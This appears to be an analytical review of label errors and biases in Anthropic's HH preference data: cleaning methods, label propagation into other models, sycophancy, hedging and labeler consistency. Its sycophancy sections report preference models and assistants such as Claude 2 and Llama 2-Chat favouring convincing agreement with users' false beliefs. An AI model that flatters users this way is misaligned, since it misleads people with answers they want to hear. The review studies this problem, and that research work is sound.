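Language models can agree with each other more closely than they agree with people. Dsouza and Kovatchev had pairs of models label the 720 items according to which answer was easier for each model to predict. In most pairings, the weighted kappa between the models was above 0.8, while their agreement with the students was moderate. These were not reward models, but the result is a reason not to treat a near-unanimous vote as independent evidence.

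Yeh and colleagues used the votes to make a cleaned dataset, HH-Clean. They reversed a label when no model's vote matched it, and deleted harmlessness pairs when only one to three votes matched the label. GPT-4o rated a model trained on HH-Clean at least as good as one trained on the original data for 77 of 100 prompts. This shows that the cleaning moved the model toward answers that GPT-4o rates highly. It is weaker evidence that the labels became more correct, especially because most of the committee's models were trained using GPT-4's scores.

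### Labels that look wrong because of how researchers split the pairs

Some of the highest estimates come from studies that split the pairs. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched for texts whose labels differed from those of similar texts. When they split each harmlessness pair into two conversations, one labeled harmless and the other harmful, they flagged 15.1% of the labels. When they kept the pairs whole, they flagged 5.4%.

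The difference arises because the less harmful of two answers can still be harmful. Suppose that answer quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that answers above 0.5 are good, that each pair contains two random answers, and that labelers always choose the better one. Both answers will be good in a quarter of the pairs, so one good answer will be labeled "bad", and both will be bad in another quarter, so one bad answer will be labeled "good". After the pairs are split, a quarter of the single labels will look wrong even though every comparison was right. Zhu and colleagues attribute the low quality of the split data primarily to this problem.

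They also flagged 12.4% of the labels in Anthropic's red-teaming dataset, a separate release in which each whole conversation has a harmfulness rating. Here too they cut long conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the whole conversation's label. In one flagged example, a user asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help the user needs. The exchange is labeled "harmful", which is wrong, but the original rating may have been right for the full conversation.

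The 39% figure comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for probable label errors, on 321,600 samples from the HH data and flagged 125,334. The 321,600 samples are exactly twice the number of training pairs, so they apparently treated each answer as a separate sample. If so, their figure is inflated in the same way and is a poor measure of how many comparisons are wrong.

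### How cleaning can entrench a shared mistake

Zhu and colleagues' method assumes that similar texts should have the same label, so it treats a label as suspect if it differs from those of similar texts. This works well for random errors, which are usually outnumbered by correct labels. But if labelers chose a fluent false etymology in 80 of 100 similar pairs and the honest answer in the other 20, the method would tend to flag the 20 correct labels.

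The same thing can happen when researchers clean data with a reward model trained on it. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the original HH labels, reversed the 25% of labels that conflicted with the model's scores, and treated the resulting labels as correct in its experiments. In the etymology example, the reward model would learn to score the false answer higher, and reversing the conflicting labels would increase the number of wrong labels from 80 to 100.

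The reversal improved the finished model, which beat the version without preference training 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for a model trained on the original labels. Many of the reversed labels were therefore probably wrong. But a reward model can also disagree with a label because the pair is difficult or the model is poor. Anthropic's preference model failed to predict between 26% and 33% of labelers' choices, depending on the phase of collection, so a disagreement rate of 25% is about what to expect even if many of those choices were reasonable.

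### A 2026 audit with AI judges

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, also compared each pair with its neighbors. They measured the probability a language model gave to the recorded choice before and after they showed it a similar pair with its label, then flagged the 5.3% of training pairs with the most unusual results. A stronger model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged each flagged pair alongside the neighbor that contradicted it most.

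Gemini marked the label as faulty in 32% of the flagged pairs and 15% of randomly selected ones, so the method is better than chance at finding such labels. The 15% is also an estimate for the whole dataset, though showing Gemini each pair next to a contradictory neighbor may have made it more likely to mark a label as faulty.

Song and colleagues used three AI judges on the test data, and the judges often disagreed. Any two agreed on 60% to 68% of the pairs, and all three agreed on 48%. Gemini confirmed 191 errors, but all three judges confirmed only 38. The researchers found that the judges differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong. There is no human verdict to show which level of strictness is right, and the researchers acknowledge that AI models may agree partly because they have similar biases.

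They also trained a model on the uncleaned data. Its preferences matched only 41% of the labels Gemini had faulted, compared with 71% of the labels in a clean sample. The faulted labels evidently conflicted with the rest of the data, but a correct label would also conflict if similar examples were mislabeled.

Correcting the labels made little difference to the model's accuracy. The researchers reversed 2,890 labels, deleted another 974 pairs and trained a new model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on the original test data was 69.0%, compared with 68.5% for the model trained on the uncorrected data. They trained only one model on each version, so the gain is uncertain. One would expect a small gain if most of the corrected labels were random mistakes, which largely average out in training.

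Together, the published estimates for the HH data look like this:

| Source | Standard for the labels | Unit | Suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Labels of similar texts | Harmlessness pairs | 5.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Labels of similar texts | Split harmlessness conversations | 15.1% |
| Song and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Random training pairs | 14.9% |
| *RLTHF* | Reward model trained on the same labels | Pairs | 25% |
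| Yeh and colleagues | At most three of eight reward models agree | Pairs | 25.8% |
| Pan and colleagues | Cleanlab | Apparently single answers | 39.0% |

### Slips, forced choices and disputed standards

If a labeler clicks the wrong button or misreads a question, a second careful look would correct the label. When both answers are harmful or useless, the labeler may have no good reason to choose either, so a second look wouldn't help. A labeler may also have a good reason that other people reject, such as preferring a direct answer to a clarifying question.

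Collecting more labels helps with some of these causes more than others. Slips mostly average out, and so do forced choices, unless labelers all decide by something like length. Disputes about standards can persist even with many more labels if a company's labelers mostly hold one view and its users another.

Of these studies, only Yeh and colleagues' can separate the three, because the people who checked the pairs could reject both answers and explained their reasoning. The researchers examined the pairs whose label no reward model had supported and the three people had also voted against, and attributed 64% of them to mislabeling. Since no model agreed with the label on 7.1% of the dataset, slips of this kind make up at most about 4.6% of it. That is a rough figure from a sample of 40 pairs, and slips may also occur where some models agreed with the label.

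Mislabeling accounted for only 2% of the pairs on which the three people disagreed with each other. In 37%, they had different thresholds, such as how bad an answer must be before it counts as bad; in 29%, they had different criteria; and in 28%, the question was highly subjective. When a majority judged both answers bad, the usual reasons were harmful suggestions (39%) or false or irrelevant information (36%).

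Even these categories depend on judgment. In one pair that Yeh and colleagues count as a mistake, a user wants to organize a funeral for a friend's relative. The chosen answer recommends contacting a funeral service, and the rejected one recommends first asking what the friend wants. The rejected answer is more considerate, but someone who asked for practical help might prefer the chosen one, so one could just as well call this a disputed standard.

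The other studies distinguish less clearly between kinds of doubtful label. Chehbouni and colleagues show that forced choices are probably common in the harmlessness data, but they can't identify slips because they didn't compare the two answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students could choose "neither", but that choice doesn't show whether both answers were good or both were bad. Methods that look for labels at odds with the rest of the data can flag slips, random choices and unusual but reasonable opinions without telling them apart. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) doesn't allow for ties, because its definition of cleaning requires a reliable label to mark one of the two answers as better.

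None of these studies is well suited to finding false answers that look right to almost everyone. The people who checked the 160 pairs could have missed a wrong date as easily as the original labelers did, and the reward models might also have scored the answer with that date higher. To find such errors, someone would have to look up the factual claims in a random sample of answers, including answers everyone agreed on.

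### How the labels reached other models

Meta trained its safety reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons as well as its own, so the Llama 2 and Anthropic projects were not independent. If both companies' assistants refuse the same harmless question, some of the same labels may be behind both refusals. The agreement therefore doesn't show that two separate groups of labelers reached the same conclusion.

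Meta's safety filter could catch some labeling mistakes in Meta's own data, but it probably would not have caught the same mistakes in Anthropic's. The filter needed a safety label for each answer, and Anthropic's comparisons had none unless Meta added them.

The overall effect may have been small. If a third of Meta's 1.4 million comparisons were about safety, Anthropic's 43,966 would have made up about 8.5% of the combined total. Anthropic's share could have been much larger on subjects that Meta's labelers seldom raised. Training the same reward model without Anthropic's comparisons would show how much difference they made.

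Chehbouni and colleagues count more than 200 models trained on Anthropic's data. They also read 100 of the most relevant papers citing Anthropic's work, as ranked by Google Scholar, and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data as a benchmark for training methods or cited the work as background. Half of the papers mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, which the literature often treats as an unavoidable result of making models safer. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that poor data and oversimplified goals may cause part of it. Their experiment partly supports this, because a model that has learned to reply that it doesn't understand will seem both safer and less helpful.

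Some later datasets reused Anthropic's material without its labels. BeaverTails, with more than 300,000 question-answer pairs, drew on Anthropic's red-teaming data, but new labelers checked every answer against 14 categories of harm. Errors in Anthropic's labels would therefore not carry over, although gaps in what the red-teamers asked about could.

Errors in the test data make a good model look worse. Song and colleagues had three models choose between the answers in the test pairs. The models disagreed with the human label on about 37% of all pairs, but on 73% to 83% of the 191 pairs whose labels Gemini had judged wrong. If Gemini was right about those labels, the models lost points for choosing the better answer.

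## Systematic preferences in the released Anthropic data

One doubtful label could be a slip, but a tendency across thousands of pairs must have a common cause. Suppose, for example, that one answer in each of 10,000 pairs sounds more confident, and that this is unrelated to which answer labelers choose. The more confident answer should then win about half the time, and chance would rarely move its share by more than 1 percentage point. Random slips would not create a larger lead, and they would shrink a real one. If labelers prefer the confident answer in 60% of pairs but click the wrong button 20% of the time, the recorded share is only 56%.

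However, a shared preference may be a good one, such as a preference for truthful answers. It is a shared error only if it conflicts with an outside standard.

### Broken links and polished answers

Anthropic's own researchers, Bai and colleagues, noticed that workers often preferred answers with broken web links. The researchers call such links probably one of the simplest possible lies to debunk, since anyone can click on them.

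Choosing answers with dead links is the clearest example of a shared error in the HH data, because whether a link works is a matter of fact. But the paper doesn't report how often labelers did this, and an answer with a dead link may still have been the better one for other reasons. Researchers could test this better with the released text by collecting the pairs in which only one answer contains a link, checking a web archive to see whether the page existed at the time, and comparing how often labelers chose answers with working and dead links. If the rates were similar for otherwise comparable answers, labelers were probably rewarding the appearance of a source.

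In all three of its confident errors, the preference model favored a polished but misleading answer. It could have learned this preference from labelers who trusted answers that looked well researched, though unfamiliar text may also have caused the errors.

RLHF training on this data still improved large models' scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, so the labels did not favor falsehood in general. If polished answers fooled labelers, it was probably on questions where errors were hard to spot.

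### How much agreement with the user mattered

AI assistants often tell users what they want to hear, a tendency known as sycophancy. To find out whether human feedback was partly responsible, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed 15,000 randomly chosen pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then used logistic regression to predict the labelers' choices:

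P(A chosen) = σ( α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃ )

Here φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each coefficient α measures how much its feature matters, and σ is the same function that turns a reward model's scores into a probability.

Sharma and colleagues found that any one feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points. If two answers are equal in every respect, each has a 50% chance. If one then becomes more authoritative and nothing else changes, a coefficient of 0.24 raises its chance to σ(0.24), or 56%. The effect is smaller when other features already favor one answer. An answer with an 80% chance would rise only to 84%.

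No single feature mattered much, but small effects can add up. An answer with an advantage on three features, each with a coefficient of 0.24, has a 67% chance of being chosen. This is how the regression could predict 71.3% of choices on pairs not used to fit it, about as many as Anthropic's largest preference model.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the features most predictive of which answer labelers preferred. This held when the researchers left out different sixths of the data and when they hid other features from the regression, though in some of these tests an authoritative tone was more predictive. Labelers also favored truthful answers, other things being equal, which put sycophantic answers at a disadvantage when they were false.

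These results call for some caution because GPT-4's overall assessment of an answer may have affected its labels for particular features. It could have labeled an answer it favored as both more truthful and closer to the user's views. The researchers checked its labels by hand and got similar results with Claude 2, but both models could have this bias.

The other reason is that "matching" covers more than agreeing with a user's false beliefs. GPT-4 had to decide which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". If a vegetarian asks for dinner ideas, an answer without meat matches the user's preferences, and labelers should choose it. The regression does not distinguish such an answer from one that agrees with a user that the Earth is flat.

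### Agreement when the user is right

Three years later, a team at Meta addressed this problem in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). They counted agreement as sycophantic only if the situation called for correcting or qualifying what the user had said. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to judge whether the user's claim was valid and to place each answer on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge to explicit agreement.

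They found 18,060 examples in the HH data in which the user made a claim. The chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of them, equally agreeable in 39.6% and less agreeable in 24.9%. Excluding ties, labelers chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. This preference is modest, and the figure does not control for other differences between the answers, such as politeness.

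The preference also depended on what the user had claimed. The table shows how much more often labelers chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | Gap in the HH data | Gap in Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 |
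| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 |

Anthropic's labelers favored agreement most when the user was right, and much less when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Chosen answers were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to agree inappropriately. The gap between chosen and rejected answers fell from 12.5 points when the stakes were low to 2.9 points when they were high. These results weaken the idea that the labelers simply liked flattery.

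The 3.4-point gap is uncertain, however. The researchers reported every category with more than 100 pairs, and chance could move a gap based on 100 pairs by about 15 points in either direction. Gemini's errors could also put claims in the wrong row. When checked against people's judgments, Gemini matched the majority on 92% of 299 items.

The Chatbot Arena figures come from a public website where people vote between two models' answers. Its users favored agreement most strongly when the claim was invalid. They were often asking about their own lives, whereas Anthropic's workers made up many of their requests and had less reason to want reassurance. That might explain the difference, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test it. In a third dataset, Community Alignment, people from five countries compared answers that reflected different values. The overall gap there was only 1.5 points,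 and people slightly preferred disagreement to agreement when a moral claim was invalid. A preference for agreement therefore seems to depend on who is choosing and what they are asked to do.

Labelers can produce a sycophantic model even if they usually prefer agreement only when the user is right. Suppose the user is right in 80% of a set of pairs, and labelers choose the agreeing answer in 65% of those. When the user is wrong, they choose the correction 55% of the time. The agreeing answer then wins 61% of all the pairs. If the reward model can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones, it will score agreement about 0.4 points higher than correction whether or not the user is right. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not solve this, but adding conversations in which the user is wrong might.

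### Misconceptions as an outside standard

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment in which it was clearer which answers were wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that brown sugar is healthier than white sugar. A user stated the misconception and asked for a comment, and the researchers compared two answers, one that convincingly agreed with the user and one that corrected the user.

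They first tested a preference model that had learned partly from the HH data and was used to train Claude 2. It preferred the sycophantic answer 95% of the time over a correction that didn't explain why the user was wrong. The missing explanation partly accounts for that figure. The model usually preferred corrections that included an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time.

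Five crowdworkers then compared each sycophantic answer with a correction that included an explanation. They tended to choose the correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. They had no internet access, so they were in a similar position to someone who doesn't check the facts. They were not the person who held the mistaken belief and had no personal reason to want agreement, so some apparently just found the wrong answer convincing.

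This comes closer to demonstrating a shared error than the regression does, because the researchers had checked that the beliefs were false. But the crowdworkers were not the people who had labeled the HH data, and the test was unusually hard because the researchers had generated 4,096 sycophantic candidates for each misconception and used a preference model to pick the best. Ordinary model answers in 2021 and 2022 would rarely have been as persuasive.

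Sharma and colleagues suggest that combining more people's preferences could reduce sycophancy. That would help only with misconceptions that most people recognize. Letting labelers look things up would be better for the others.

Preferences like these can affect a model's answers. In another test, the researchers used the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model they had told to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. With a perfect judge of truth, the figure would have been about 25%, because for some misconceptions none of the candidates corrected the user.

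The effect on finished assistants is less clear. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, some kinds of sycophancy increased, such as praising an argument more because the user liked it. But Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must also have contributed. When the researchers used the preference model to choose among up to 32 answers from an ordinary helpful model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured fell.

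Llama 2-Chat, whose helpfulness reward model was trained partly on Anthropic's comparisons, was sycophantic too. Its accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer. Meta's own labels or other parts of its training could have caused this, so the result doesn't show that the sycophancy came from Anthropic's labelers.

### Hedging, refusals and formatting

Sharma and colleagues could find only preferences for features on their list. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that doesn't need a list. For each pair of answers, they represented each answer as a long series of numbers that captures its meaning and subtracted one series from the other. They then trained a small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe these differences using 32 features, about four of which apply to any one pair.

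The features have no names at first, so a language model looked at example pairs and wrote a short description of each. The researchers kept a description only if it predicted the feature in other pairs, which left 24 for the HH data. Finally, they used logistic regression to estimate how each feature was related to labelers' choices, controlling for the difference in word count. These were some of the results:

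| Feature of the answer | Change in chance of being chosen | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone without profanity | +14 points | 11% |
| Generic closing question, such as "Anything else?" | +8 points | 9% |
| Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | +7 points | 24% |
| Verbose, detailed answer | +2 points | 25% |
| Uncertainty or deflection instead of a specific answer | −14 points | 23% |
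| Help with a violent or illegal request instead of a refusal | −14 points | 9% |

Each change is the difference between how often an answer wins when it has the feature and how often it wins when the other answer has it. If the two answers are otherwise evenly matched, −14 points means an answer wins about 43% of the time when it has the feature and 57% when the other answer has it. Sharma and colleagues measured from the 50% midpoint, so the same effect would be about 7 points on their scale.

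The penalty for uncertainty is one of the largest effects and applies to nearly a quarter of the pairs. It is surprising because Anthropic asked workers in its detailed instructions to reward suitable humility. Apparently workers' preference for a specific answer outweighed this instruction, or many of them never read it.

But the labelers may have been right. Movva and colleagues tried to remove questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, so most of the remaining conversations were about advice, opinions or other subjective matters. If someone asks for birthday party ideas and the model says it isn't sure what they mean, it has failed to help. The finding doesn't show that labelers preferred a wrong answer to a factual question over an honest "I don't know".

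Movva and colleagues worry that a model trained on these choices may learn to avoid expressing uncertainty, even when it doesn't know the answer, instead of learning to help where it can. They cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that training on the HH data makes models more overconfident. This could also explain why Anthropic's preference model favored the polished answer about American elections, even if its labelers would have noticed the mistake.

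The penalty for helping with harmful requests follows from the red-teaming task, in which the less harmful answer counts as "chosen". On Chatbot Arena, where nobody told voters to prefer the less harmful answer, a refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. A developer who mixed the two datasets would train a reward model on opposing preferences.

The regression controls for word count, so the 2 points for verbose answers measure only what a detailed style added among answers of the same length. Labelers could also have strongly preferred longer answers, and this figure would not capture that.

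None of the 24 features concerns headings or bulleted lists. On Chatbot Arena, the two answers differed in such formatting in 45% of pairs, and having it raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 points. Anthropic's labelers may have liked formatting just as much, but their labels can reveal that preference only where the two answers differ in formatting, and the models of 2021 and 2022 probably produced few headings. If so, a developer can't use the HH data to find out whether those labelers would overrate formatted answers today.

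Some correlations are probably side effects of something else. Answers that explicitly mentioned children had an 8-point advantage, but labelers probably weren't looking for that. Perhaps answers that objected to a harmful request often mentioned children. Movva and colleagues don't claim that the features caused labelers' choices, but they point out that a model can learn a feature whether or not it did. A reward model could therefore give extra points for mentioning children even if no labeler cared about it.

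The list is also far from complete. For the HH data, the features captured only 30% of a reward model's advantage over guessing, compared with 93% for Chatbot Arena. The features must miss much of what made Anthropic's labelers predictable, such as whether an answer suited the question. The method looked only at the answers, and including the questions improved predictions somewhat. The features could also miss other shared habits, good or bad, that nobody has described.

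### Why labeler identities matter

These analyses describe the average choice in the dataset, not the typical labeler. Anthropic's comparison files don't show who made each choice, which is a serious gap because about 20 workers had produced most of the data at one stage.

Suppose labelers chose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time. Everyone might have a slight preference for agreeable answers. Or five prolific workers, each responsible for 4% of the comparisons, might choose the agreeable answer 80% of the time, while everyone else has no preference. Hiring more people from the same pool would reduce the overall preference in the second case but not in the first. In the second case, Anthropic could also talk to the five workers or give their labels less weight.

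Sharma and colleagues left out a random sixth of the data, but this can't distinguish these cases because the same prolific workers would appear in every subset. Anthropic's test with two halves of the data has the same weakness.

Community Alignment, a dataset from the *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* project, was the only one of the seven datasets in Movva and colleagues' study with enough data on individual labelers to analyze how their preferences differed. On average, its labelers strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimated that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. Preferences about whether an answer should discuss food varied little from person to person.

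New labels could partly make up for the missing labeler identities in Anthropic's data. If 100 new labelers each judged 25 pairs of answers that differed in agreeableness, and their habits varied by 10 points, as in the earlier example, researchers could estimate the average preference to within about 3 points. Finding the same 6-point preference would suggest that it wasn't just a habit of Anthropic's most prolific workers. The pairs would have to come from the existing data, since newer models' answers differ in other ways.

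The red-team transcripts in the same repository may also help trace the data to individual workers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* includes a datasheet that documents the attacks. If researchers can group the transcripts by worker, they can check whether a few people supplied most of the attacks on a particular subject. Where the same conversation also appears in the harmlessness comparisons, matching the text could reveal which choices came from the same person. But this would not help with the helpfulness data, which provides most of the evidence for sycophancy and overconfidence. The transcripts' ratings also apply to whole conversations, so they can't serve as second labels for individual comparisons.

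### Whether labelers would make the same choice again

Labeler identities would also let researchers check whether each person's ratings are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with two other datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for cases in which the same person had rated the same or very similar material more than once, and counted ratings at least 15 points apart as inconsistent. Ratings were inconsistent in 20% of the cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

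Some people gave extremely different scores to identical or similar messages. One person saw the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters tended to give lower harm ratings, which is why removing them changed the majority's verdict on so many prompts. The researchers applied that filter only to PluriHarms, not to PRISM.

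Part of the pattern may come from the rating scale. Someone who rates nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 can't differ by 15 points and will look consistent as well as strict, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has more room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

If Anthropic's less consistent red-teamers were also more tolerant of harm, their labels would have biased the harmlessness data toward tolerating harm. Nobody can check this in the released comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items needed for this test.

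A consistency check would still miss many shared errors. A labeler who always trusts the answer with a web link, whether or not the link works, is perfectly consistent. Researchers would have to open the links to find that habit, and they could count the labelers who had it only if they knew which labeler made each choice. If Anthropic still has the records, it could add an arbitrary number for each labeler to the files without revealing anyone's name.
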